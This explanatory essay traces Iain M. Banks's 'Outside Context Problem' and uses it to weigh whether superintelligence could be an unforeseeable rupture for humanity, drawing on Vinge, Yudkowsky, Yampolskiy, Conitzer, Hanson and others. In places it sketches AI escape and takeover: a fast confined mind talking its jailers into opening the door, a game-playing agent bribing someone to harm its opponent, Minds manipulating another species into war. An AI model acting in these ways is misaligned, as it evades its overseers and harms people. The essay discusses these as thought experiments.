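# The Outside Context Problem as a way of thinking about machine intelligence and civilisational rupture

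## What an Outside Context Problem is and where the phrase comes from

An Outside Context Problem is an event of a kind a civilisation has never thought of. Most civilisations meet such a problem only once, because it ends them. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks coined the phrase in his 1996 science fiction novel *Excession*. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used it to ask whether the arrival of superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would be such an event for humanity.

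Banks wrote that most civilisations meet an Outside Context Problem just once, "rather in the same way a sentence encountered a full stop". His example is a tribe on a fertile island. It has invented the wheel or writing, its neighbours are peaceful because they are either cooperative or enslaved, and it uses its spare labour to build temples to itself. It has power its ancestors could hardly have dreamed of. Then an iron ship with no sails comes into the bay, trailing steam, and men carrying long, odd-looking sticks walk up the beach. They tell the islanders that they have "just been discovered", that they are now subjects of an Emperor who wants tax from them, and that some holy men would like to talk to their priests.

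*Cultural Marxism 5*, an Eruditorum Press essay on the novel, calls this very possibly the most-quoted paragraph of Banks's career. It also points out that science fiction is full of meetings between strong and weak civilisations, but writers nearly always take the strong one's point of view and worry about whether it should interfere. Banks wrote his paragraph in the second person and put the reader in the weaker civilisation.

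### A battleship among wooden ships

Part of the idea came from Sid Meier's computer game *Civilization* (1991), in which the player leads a band of settlers through several thousand years of history against rival peoples. Banks played it a great deal, and deleted it from his hard drive when he began writing *Excession*. Peter Tieryas's *On Iain M. Banks and the Video Game that Inspired Excession* (Reactor, 2015) quotes Banks telling the magazine *SFX* that a player is doing nicely until "this great battleship comes steaming in", and a fleet of wooden sailing ships has no hope against it. Tieryas remembers the same experience from his own childhood. He would spend hours connecting his cities, then enemy ships would land men with guns when he had only swords and spears, and he would start again.

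Unlike the islanders, someone who plays *Civilization* knows from the rules that battleships exist and hopes to build some. The player is shocked that somebody else has built them centuries sooner, but can start a new game after losing. The game therefore supplied the suddenness and the mismatch. The ignorance and the finality appear only from the viewpoint of the people on the map, who have never heard of steam.

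In SFFWorld's 1997 *Interview with Iain M. Banks*, Banks listed many favourites and influences, including Sid Meier and the American novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge had argued in 1993 that nobody can see past the creation of superhuman intelligence. His claim is about the limits of prediction and doesn't depend on an outsider arriving. Banks came up with the phrase "Outside Context Problem" and the island example.

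### Four conditions

Banks gave an example and a joke about punctuation but no definition, so anyone who applies the phrase to something other than his island has to decide which features of the island matter. Four seem to matter, based on an analysis of the passage, though Banks never listed them himself.

1. Nobody in the society conceived of the event beforehand.
2. It comes suddenly, from outside.
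3. It far outmatches the society.
4. It ends the society or remakes it.

The wording of the story supports the first condition. The islanders mistake guns for sticks and tax for presents, because those are the closest things they already know.

Still, not everything about that morning is new to the islanders. They may well keep slaves, so they know what subjection is, and they have priests of their own. If someone had asked them the year before whether a stronger people might one day conquer the island, they would have understood the question and perhaps pictured a great many canoes. But they could not have described a ship that moves without wind or paddles, or a weapon that looks like a stick and kills a man across a beach. The first condition therefore comes in degrees, because a society can have a general notion of an event and lack every detail it would need to act on it. Much of the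 disagreement over machine intelligence is about whether having the general notion is enough to stop an event from counting as an Outside Context Problem.

The second condition is met because the ship arrives from the sea on a single day, and no islander helped build it. Its arrival is sudden only to the islanders. The shipyards and the empire took generations to grow, and a clerk in the Emperor's navy office probably considered the voyage routine.

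The third condition is the plainest, since the tribe cannot handle even one ship and the empire behind it can send others. Banks deliberately portrays the islanders at their height. They are doing splendidly by the only measures they have, which are comparisons with their ancestors and their neighbours.

The full stop in Banks's passage is the end of the tribe as a people that governs itself and worships in its own way. Nobody dies, but the islanders acquire a ruler, a tax and the offer of a new religion. The fourth condition therefore has to say "ends or remakes". It also has to be read a little loosely, because Banks wrote that *most* civilisations meet such a problem just once, and that they *tended* to meet it as a full stop. This leaves room for a civilisation that survives one, which is the subject of his novel.

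### The Culture meets one

The Culture, the setting of ten of Banks's books, is an interstellar society without money or scarcity. It is run by machines called Minds, which are superintelligent in the sense given above. The Culture is usually the strongest party in the story, but a review on the blog SelfAwarePatterns (2026) calls *Excession* a role reversal. In that book, a perfectly black sphere turns up at the edge of Culture space. It appears to be older than the universe, and neither the Culture nor its technological equals can learn anything by probing it. The Minds call the object an "excession", meaning something excessive, for instance in power, and they call the situation it creates an Outside Context Problem.

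In the book that introduced the phrase, the superintelligent machines are in the tribe's position, so people who now use it to describe what such machines might do to humanity are reversing the roles.

Unlike the island tribe, the Minds had a term for such problems before the sphere arrived, and a group to deal with them. Glenn (2020), in *Best 1996 Adventures (9)*, describes the Interesting Times Gang as an informal group of Minds whose task is to prepare for Outside Context Problems and confront them. One likely reason for the difference is that the Culture is normally the more advanced side in such encounters. It often interferes in less advanced societies for what it takes to be their own good, so it must have had many chances to see these encounters from the arriving side.

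The preparation goes badly because some members of the Gang see the crisis as an opportunity. They have long wanted to stop the Affront, a fast-expanding species that practises systematic cruelty on its subjects and its own females. To give the Culture an excuse for war, they manipulate the Affront into stealing a store of mothballed Culture warships and setting off to claim the sphere. Tieryas notes in his Reactor essay that the scheme was hundreds of years in the making. Banks compared the behaviour of some of his Minds to that of "barbarian kings presented with the promise of gold in the hills".

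As the stolen fleet approaches, an enormous ship called the *Sleeper Service* sends out 80,000 remote-controlled warships to counter it. The sphere releases a wave of destructive energy towards the *Sleeper Service*. In desperation, the ship's Mind transmits a complete copy of itself into the sphere, and the attack stops. Then the sphere vanishes and the short war ends. An epilogue reveals that the sphere was a sentient being that served as a bridge for travellers between universes, and that it had also judged that the locals were not ready to learn what lies beyond their own.

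The sphere clearly meets two of the four conditions. It came suddenly and from further outside than any steamship, and it outmatched everyone who went near it.

The Excession meets the first condition at best halfway. In GamesRadar's *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two*, Banks told readers of *SFX* in 2010 that universes in the Culture books nest like the layers of an onion, and that the Excession is a symptom of something that can travel between the layers. He said this is "incredibly exciting to the Culture because they can't do this", which implies that the Culture already had some idea of the feat. The Minds also knew that others had surpassed them. Banks's own essay on the setting, reposted as Adactio's *A few notes on The Culture*, mentions older civilisations that had left the normal universe altogether for lives "even less comprehensible". The Minds therefore had a label for the class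 and some notion of what a member of it might be able to do, but they did not know what this one wanted.

The fourth condition is not met, because the Culture carries on much as before. Most of the damage comes from those who tried to exploit the sphere or the excitement about it.

It is better to take Banks's "most" at face value and read the fourth condition as the usual outcome, which a particular case may escape. Saying that the Minds mislabelled the Excession, and that it was never an Outside Context Problem, seems too strict given that Banks built the novel around it. On the looser reading, however, nobody facing such a problem can tell whether the fourth condition will be met until the event is over. While the sphere was present, the Minds could establish that it had come from outside and was far stronger than they were, but not whether it would be the end of them. Anyone who applies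 the phrase to an unfinished event is therefore making a forecast as well as describing it, and it is fair to ask what the forecast is based on.

The name and the committee also seem to have achieved little in the novel. The fleet was a mistake, the transmission that stopped the attack was improvised, and the sphere left for reasons of its own. If it had wanted tax, the Culture would presumably have paid. A novelist arranged all this, so it is not evidence of how such meetings go, and what happened to real societies in the islanders' place is a question for historians. The novel does show that the man who coined the phrase thought a civilisation could have a word for such problems, meet one, and survive.

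### What scholars have made of it

Academic writers began using the phrase within about a decade. Jackson and Heilman (2008) titled their chapter on liberalism and the Other in Banks's work *Outside Context Problems*, and Duggan (2018) titled his contribution to a volume on Banks's science fiction *Inside the Whale and Outside Context Problems*.

Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, a scholar of international relations and the first of that 2008 pair, set out his view of the novel in an obituary of Banks for the blog Duck of Minerva in June 2013. He takes the Culture to be an idealised version of present-day liberal societies, including their temptation to use illiberal means for liberal ends. In *Excession*, he writes, it meets something that even its Minds "simply can't understand", and it loses its self-confidence as it confronts the limits of instrumental, scientific reason. On this reading, only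 the first condition matters, because the failure to understand is enough to shake the Culture whether or not any harm follows. The reading is attractive, but it fits some of the Minds better than others. Those that saw the sphere as a pretext for a war they already wanted do not seem to have lost any confidence. Jackson half concedes this when he says that the Culture's responses range from the sublime to the ridiculous.

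Jackson calls the Culture's predicament the dilemma of liberal empire. Norman, in *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, a doctoral thesis at Brunel University London, disputes that the Culture is an empire. He regards it as a utopia that people built through six radical breaks with the non-utopian present, which included leaving behind scarcity and capitalism and taking control of ageing and death. He argues that the Culture keeps changing constantly to avoid stagnation.

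Norman's account is mostly about other things, but it helps clarify the conditions. Each of those six breaks changed life at least as much as the Emperor's tax collectors changed it on the island. None of them was an Outside Context Problem, because the people concerned wanted the change and brought it about themselves. A large transformation is evidently not enough, and it must also come from outside, as the second condition says. This makes it harder to apply the phrase to machines that humans build on purpose. The fourth condition is also hard to apply to a society that never stops remaking itself, because it is not obvious what would count as something else having remade it.

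### Black swans, unknown unknowns and existential risks

Three better-known terms cover some of the same ground, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable with Banks's.

A black swan, in the sense that the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb made popular in 2007, is a rare event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme effect, and looks explicable once it has happened. A standard example is the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 per cent in a day. Such a fall was practically impossible according to the usual statistical models of share prices, but every trader knew what a crash was, and most could have named the year 1929. They had misjudged a probability, in a quantity they already watched, and the index made up the loss within about two years. The islanders, by contrast, had never considered the chance of a steamship at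 all. (Taleb's title comes from a case closer to theirs: Europeans took it for granted that all swans were white until they reached Australia.) A black swan can also be a piece of good luck, whereas an Outside Context Problem is hardly ever good for the society that has it.

An unknown unknown is something that people do not know they do not know. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the expression famous at a press briefing in 2002. It covers only the first of the four conditions for an Outside Context Problem. Before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, physicists ran cathode-ray tubes without knowing that the tubes emitted them. They were as ignorant of X-rays as the islanders were of steam, but Röntgen's discovery led to a new branch of medicine. Most unknown unknowns probably matter even less, and nobody ever notices them.

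The reverse is nearly true of an existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 for a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Such a risk meets the fourth condition on the largest scale, but it need not be a surprise. A large asteroid on course for the Earth would qualify, even though astronomers have catalogued most of the big ones that come near. In 2022 NASA practised for this by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changing its orbit. An Outside Context Problem also need not be an existential risk. The ship that reached the island ended the world the tribe knew, but it posed no existential risk to humanity, because the people on board were human too.

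Some writers use Banks's phrase more loosely. Tieryas writes in Reactor that the *Sleeper Service* faces an "emotional OCP" in its guilt over two humans whose love affair it had helped along. This perhaps meets the first condition, but it stretches the others too far for them to be useful.

Banks was willing to apply the phrase to the real world, though not very seriously. When an SFFWorld interviewer asked where mankind's next Outside Context Problem would come from, he suggested a comet strike, the Internet becoming sentient, or contact with aliens rougher than the Culture. He then said that if one did turn up, it was almost certain to be "none of the above and a complete surprise". Anything people have already thought of fails the first condition. Taken strictly, that would mean nobody could ever correctly name an Outside Context Problem in advance, and machine intelligence would be ruled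 out from the start. But Banks does not seem to have held the rule that strictly, since he offered the comet and the Internet as candidates before dismissing them, and he had the Minds use the term for a sphere they could already see.

Banks returned to the subject of machines in 2010, in an email exchange that Roberts (2014) published in the magazine *Strange Horizons*. He strongly suspected that AI was inevitable, barring catastrophes, and saw no point in debating whether it was possible. He compared such debates to those of the engineers who once thought they had proved that no rocket could lift even its own weight into orbit. They had not thought of building rockets in stages. He thought debates about what AI would be like were probably worth having as a form of preparation, but premature and too speculative to be of much use.

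## Vernor Vinge's argument that superhuman intelligence cannot be foreseen

Banks thought it too early to say much about what AI would be like. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave a reason it might always be too early. He argued that people face a prediction barrier and cannot foresee what follows the creation of minds greater than their own. If he was right, superintelligence is outside human concepts much as the steamship was outside the islanders', and no amount of warning would change that.

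### The essay of 1993

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He listed four routes: computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence; links between people and computers might grow so close that the user counts as superhuman; and biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Having several routes made him more confident, because a proof that machines cannot think, for example, would leave the biological route open.

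Every route to superhuman intelligence except the biological one depends on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his date on that trend. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge was specific. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is now about four years away.

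Vinge argued that minds greater than human ones would speed up invention, including the invention of still greater minds. He compared this to the human advantage over natural selection, which tests a new design by letting animals live or die with it. Humans can try out ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would leave people about as far behind as people left the other animals. The British statistician I. J. Good had described this process of minds building greater minds in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought Good had not pursued the disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

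Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the Singularity because existing models of the future stop working there. He explained in 1998 that he was thinking of the word's use in general relativity for a place where a smooth, simple model fails, and that he never meant that anything becomes infinite.

Vinge's evidence that the models were already failing came from his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology would really do. They felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wilder inventions a million years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations soon ran into the unknowable, and even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to beings who were no longer human. This is weak evidence on its own, because a novelist needs characters and dialogue, and may be unable to write about a setting even if a forecaster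 could say a good deal about it. Banks avoided the problem by giving his Minds human vanities, which helped the novels but probably reveals nothing about superintelligence.

Vinge had a better argument for the prediction barrier in his distinction between weak and strong superhumanity, though it depends on the strong kind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs fast. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each second the masters took to reply would feel like eleven and a half days to the prisoner, who would sooner or later think of some "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Such a mind would be very hard to keep up with, but its jailers could in principle read a transcript of its thoughts and follow them. A strongly superhuman mind differs in kind. Vinge illustrated this with a dog's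 mind running at enormous speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce a single human insight. If some possible minds are as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, a transcript would not help us understand them.

Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the Singularity. He allowed that it might never come, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, in which case the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. But he wrote that if it can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He also thought that building rules into the machine would not help. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly different version of the same essay, Vinge (1993) argues that rules strict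 enough to work would make a weaker machine, and that competition would favour the more dangerous ones.

This argument from competition is more convincing for the early steps toward superhuman intelligence than for the last one. Vinge wrote that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and a government that believed him would expect no advantage from building one. But he also thought the researchers themselves might not see the event coming, so such a government might still build one by accident.

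### Vinge's event and Banks's ship

Vinge's event easily meets two of the four conditions drawn from Banks's island. Superhuman intelligence would outmatch humanity, and the end of the human era would be final, even in the optimistic version where people become superhuman themselves.

The event is harder to describe as coming from outside, because the people whose era ends build the thing that ends it. "We are the initiators," Vinge wrote, and he compared them to the small thing that sets off an avalanche. But his event is as sudden as the steamship's arrival. He expected it to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps after researchers had adjusted a few parameters in a model that had done nothing interesting until then.

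Vinge named the singularity, predicted when it would happen and listed signs of its approach, such as automation moving into increasingly skilled jobs. He also expected the idea to become commonplace. Yet he wrote that the event itself might still be "a great surprise and a greater unknown". People who expect it are like an islander who has heard that stronger peoples exist but cannot picture a gun.

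Banks describes the steamship's arrival from the islanders' point of view, but his readers recognise the ship and understand that the sticks are guns. In Vinge's account, nobody knows what is coming, including Vinge. He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what happens a month or two after the Singularity, and the only one he gave there was the rise of humankind.

### Moves and results

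Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason that does not depend on a comparison with animals. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all.

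In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turned Vinge's argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof rules out little beyond perfect prediction. A beginner cannot foresee a grandmaster's whole game, but can usually foresee that the grandmaster will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy accepts this and says that people may still predict better than chance. The proof also does not account for time. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Someone working through its program with pencil and paper, at one position a minute, would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its computation.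 That person would get the moves right without being a great chess player. If people have a machine's program, then, the obstacle to predicting it may be speed, as in Vinge's weak superhumanity.

Results are much easier to foresee than moves. Chess federations rate players with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

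where d is the difference between the two ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Between equals d is 0 and E is 0.5. With a gap of 400 points the power of ten becomes 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 it is about 0.99. A spectator who cannot guess the favourite's next move can still expect the favourite to take about nine points from ten games at a gap of 400. The wider the gap, the less the spectator understands of the play and the safer the bet. Yampolskiy quotes an earlier remark of Yudkowsky's that there is a "weird balance" between the two.

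The gap in strength has to be wide for the result to be predictable. Deep Blue won its match by 3½ to 2½, a score of 0.58, which the same formula converts to an advantage of only about 60 points. Six games are too few to measure anyone's strength, but someone who knew only that the machine was 60 points better could not have predicted the result of any single game with much confidence.

The spectator also knows some things about chess that people may not know about a superintelligence. A player's rating comes from earlier games, but the first superintelligence will have no record against humanity. The rules of chess stop a losing player from doing anything off the board. Above all, the spectator knows that both players want checkmate. An agent's great ability makes the outcome easier to predict only if people know what the agent is trying to bring about. Otherwise, it only makes it more certain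 that the agent will get what it wants, whatever that is. An islander who understood guns could have forecast the outcome of a fight on the beach, but not the tax, because the tax depended on what the Emperor wanted.

People could perhaps work out something about a superhuman intelligence without knowing its goal. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital, an online encyclopaedia to which Yudkowsky contributed. Suppose explorers find an enormous alien machine and recognise superconducting cables in it. They can correctly guess that the machine moves a great deal of energy, even if they have no idea what the energy is for. The inference works because energy is useful for almost any purpose.

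### The drawing of an air conditioner

Chess and tic-tac-toe are narrow domains. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, unless it acts outside the game. Yudkowsky gives the example of a player that gets onto the Internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The real world has far more room for options that nobody has listed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term strong uncontainability for an agent that can win by methods people would not expect to work even if they saw them in advance. His example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. Running cold river water over the surfaces inside would make sense to this person at once, but a drawing of an air conditioner would not. An earlier version of the example on LessWrong, set in the tenth century, explains that the person would need to know how the pressure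 of a gas affects its temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Without that knowledge, even someone who imagined the exact blueprint by luck would have no reason to build it.

Banks's islanders see guns as long sticks, much as an eleventh-century reader could look at a drawing of an air conditioner without understanding what it does. Of all the arguments that superhuman intelligence cannot be foreseen, this one comes closest to the first condition of an Outside Context Problem, and it does not depend on minds we couldn't understand. The reader had the same kind of brain as the engineer who designed the air conditioner, but lacked about nine hundred years of accumulated knowledge. Many human-level machines, thinking quickly, might accumulate a comparable amount in much less time.

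The fact that the brains are the same also counts against the barrier. The reader could have learned the missing physics from a patient teacher in a few years, and would have recognised a cold room immediately. The example shows that people can fail to see in advance why something will work, but not that they could never understand it or could not have named the goal.

Arbital, again in Yampolskiy, gives arguments for and against expecting this from superintelligence. One argument in favour is that each century has had abilities that earlier ones could not have anticipated, so it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know the real laws of the universe. Another is that human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and past discoveries of ways to exploit it have often been surprising. One argument against is that people know some domains very well. Chemists, for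 example, understand their reactions in enough detail to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The Fermi paradox is also weak evidence against, because the absence of any sign of other civilisations would be even harder to explain if a sufficiently clever species could travel faster than light.

These arguments are mostly about different subjects, so they do not really conflict. Together, they suggest that the worst surprises are more likely in persuasion or politics than in basic chemistry. A surprise also does not prove that a superior mind caused it. Yudkowsky notes that a program less capable than people overall can still baffle them by searching where they find it hard to look.

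### Humans who serve ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that this unpredictability matters even if the machine wants what people want. A human author cannot give an example of an option no human could have dreamed of, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* he supposes that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve the ants' interests, as the ants themselves conceive of them. He writes seven short memoirs in the voices of these humans.

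In the first scenario, the humans build bridges for the ants' colonies and spear anteaters, and they do this well and contentedly. When a disease kills the ants in large numbers, the humans do nothing useful, because the ants had no concept of infection and so never gave the humans a reason to study it. In the second, the humans have more freedom and a reward for killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this because they do not know what a farm is.

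The later memoirs try to keep the benefits of human knowledge without the farms. In one, humans may study disease but may act only as they did before, so they identify a fungus and watch it spread. In another, they may only give the ants information, so they can tell the ants where the food is but cannot explain the fungus. In a third, they may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can steer an infected ant away from the nest but cannot use an antifungal. In another version, the ant hill is sacred but everything else may change. The humans fill other planets with laboratories for defending ant hills on Earth, but no ant ever travels to those planets because that would alter the hill. Finally, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them off at nearly the speed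 of light.

The ants can either limit themselves to instructions they understand, and forgo most of what humans could do for them, or let the humans use their own judgement, and largely give up control. Because Conitzer assumes throughout that the humans obey, his example shows that a prediction barrier would be a problem even with a perfectly loyal machine, since people could not ask for, or forbid, what they cannot conceive of.

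This depends on whether the gap would be that large, and Conitzer is unsure what kind of AI people will face. He considers the view that a superintelligence might understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime's work, in which case people could still contribute usefully to decisions. He thinks it implausible that human intelligence is close to a ceiling, given how recently humans appeared. He finds it more plausible that language and culture let people keep understanding more, but he sees no reason to be confident that nothing important is beyond them. He offers quantum physics as a hint that something might be, since physicists have used it for a century without acquiring much intuition for it. But they have used it very successfully, so the example also seems to support the view that people can keep understanding more.

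### The replies of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson arranged the first organised test of Vinge's claim. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) records that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Two weeks of open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

Nick Bostrom found three claims in what people called the Singularity: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came next. The first two could be true even if much about the future remained predictable. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had built unpredictability into the definition, because this tended to create "a mental block". He also pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has any reason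 to prefer one way of reaching it to another. In his essay, Vinge urged people to set initial conditions that would make things go less badly, but this advice is pointless unless they can tell, at least roughly, which conditions those are.

Bostrom offered some predictions of his own, which Yampolskiy quotes. A superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several of them competed, economic theory would describe some of their behaviour. Because people would create the first one, its values would probably be ones that influential people held at the time, so a forecaster could list the likely values and ask what world each would produce. Bostrom acknowledged that this method depends heavily on the builders making no serious mistake. He added that even someone who knew the values might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would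 best satisfy them, or imagine what living in it would be like.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the future of technology, separated three other meanings. The Singularity might be a transformation of humanity into something unknowable, the point where a long acceleration begins to slow, or a horizon beyond which people can no longer predict. He thought the idea of a transformation was the most dangerous because it closes discussion, much as "It is the Will of God" does. His later paper, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), lists nine meanings and credits the "prediction horizon" to Vinge. In LessWrong's summary, Yudkowsky divides ideas of the Singularity into three schools and puts Vinge in the "Event Horizon" school.

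The physicist Michael Nielsen objected that prediction does not require certainty. Nobody knew for sure before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence strongly favoured him. Forecasters can also rule out some possibilities. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. This limit presumably applies to a superintelligence too, but it does not help predict how such a machine would treat people, and Nielsen was much less sure that people could foresee politics or economics.

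In interviews, Vinge liked to say that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson disputed this comparison in his own comment, denying that minds form a ranking in which each is incomprehensible to those below it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they apparently cannot think abstractly at all. Humans can, and they have general languages, logic and a developing science of minds, so they should be able to grasp at least the general nature of more capable minds. A group may be able to understand an idea that is too big for one person, as groups already do with complicated machines. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee with distance, as usual, with no point beyond which foresight would suddenly fail.

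Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the open debate, thought that even the insects in such comparisons do rather well. A butterfly has no theory of human beings, but it keeps away from large animals, and some of the humans it avoids would have tried to catch it. On the few matters that concern a butterfly, its crude model works. Finney inferred that people might predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without understanding them. (The dodo had a model too, and it did not include sailors.)

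Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, applied Banks's term "Outside Context Problem" to someone who stands still while technology advances, comparing them to isolated hunter-gatherers meeting an industrial society. But he pointed out that plenty of people are not standing still. He thought those who build the technology, and revise their ideas as they go, were unlikely to lose their understanding of it altogether. This objection is good if the Singularity is gradual, but much weaker if it takes only a day or two.

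### A wall or a fog

In his replies, Vinge conceded a good deal. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years' progress, and that the advances it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He called this the mild form of his claim. Against Hanson's point about abstract thought he had only an intuition, not a "killer argument", and he had come to find a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. Although he had said that a superhuman mind could not be described, he described one fairly clearly, as a creature whose conscious part was not much deeper than a human's but which drew on enormous unconscious processing, rather like a person with extraordinarily good hunches.

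Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and had little objection to the milder wording. He thought the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants a billion years from now may be hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machine, apparently because faster processors would speed up progress. Hanson replied that progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without speeding up progress much.

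Vinge kept to the stronger version of his argument. In a message that Hanson (1998) forwarded under the heading *Singularity*, he objected to the word "horizon" because people had crossed technological horizons before and adapted, whereas he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, Vinge (2007) still held that the far side of the Singularity was unknowable, and described three futures in which it never comes because he could at least discuss those. In a 2008 interview that appears in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was probably more strongly on the side of "not being able to see beyond" than most people, and repeated his goldfish comparison.

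Nobody has made a good argument that people could never understand a superintelligence, as a goldfish could never understand people, but nobody has proved that they could either. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the question before a superintelligence exists. Hanson may be right that abstract thought is the only threshold that matters. But humans have crossed that threshold and no other, and a chimpanzee might have thought the same about using tools.

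The narrower claim about means is much better supported. People should not expect to foresee how a superintelligence would get what it wants, and they might not recognise the method if they saw it. This follows from the chess and air conditioner examples, and Vinge's critics did not really contest it. To that extent, superintelligence meets the first condition of an Outside Context Problem.

The outcome may still be easier to foresee than the means. Foreseeing it depends mainly on knowing the machine's goals, which people might be able to understand. In the island example, the most useful thing for the islanders to learn in advance would have been what the Emperor wanted, and a patient visitor could have explained tax to them without mentioning steam.

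## The comparison between machine intelligence and the arrival of a stronger civilisation

The contact comparison holds that meeting machine intelligence will be like meeting a technologically stronger people, and that the weaker side can lose control of its future even if it has a fair idea of what is happening. It requires only a stronger mind, not one that people cannot foresee, as Vinge's argument does. Of the four conditions drawn from Banks's island, it therefore requires the mismatch and the ending but not the ignorance.

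Few people who make this comparison use Banks's phrase. Banks mentioned a sentient Internet half in jest, and Damien Sullivan did not develop the idea further in his remark during the 1998 debate over Vinge's essay. Later uses of the phrase for AI seem mostly to be passing allusions, and no prominent author appears to have built an argument on it. The well-known versions of the comparison are about aliens, Incas and, most recently, immigrants.

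### Aliens, Incas and immigrants

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article on AI in the *Independent*. They imagined a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply that it will leave the lights on, they wrote, yet this was more or less how it was treating AI. Unlike the steamship in Banks's example, the aliens give advance warning, so their arrival would not be a surprise. The four were warning against complacency, and thought that success in creating AI could be the best or worst thing to happen to humanity.

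Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, made a comparison closer to Banks's island in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay in the *Atlantic*. After hearing a talk about a program that would master the board game Go by training itself, he wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture "incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them". He worried that machines would gain knowledge by processes of their own and apply it to ends for which people have no category. The Incas are an awkward example because they seem to have concluded quite early that the Spaniards were ordinary men, but were still defeated.

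The historian Yuval Noah Harari has moved from comparing AI to aliens to comparing it to immigrants. Taylor (2023), in *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*, reported his warning that the threat was coming from California instead of outer space. In a January 2026 talk at Davos, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he described the immigrants as "millions of AIs that can write love poems better than us". He said they would need no visas and would probably be loyal to a company or a government in the United States or China. He asked the leaders present whether their countries would recognise them as legal persons, able to own property and to sue. If they put off the decision for ten years, he said, somebody else would make it for them.

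Harari also told a story that he called part myth and part history. Vortigern, a king of the Britons, was losing a war against the Picts and the Scots, so he brought in Anglo-Saxon mercenaries. They won the war, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it over. Harari complained that leaders who would understand this danger with human mercenaries do not see it when they plan to have AI fight their wars.

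Vortigern knew what mercenaries were, and he hired these because they fought better than his own men, so his error has almost nothing to do with the first condition of an Outside Context Problem. Much of the story may be legend, which makes it poor evidence, but it matches AI more closely than the alien fleet does because the hosts invite the newcomers.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to today's AI, has said that people should be as worried as if they had seen an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a record of an interview in July 2025, gives his estimate of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years. In the interview he also compares current systems to a cute tiger cub, which people take in themselves, as Vortigern did his mercenaries.

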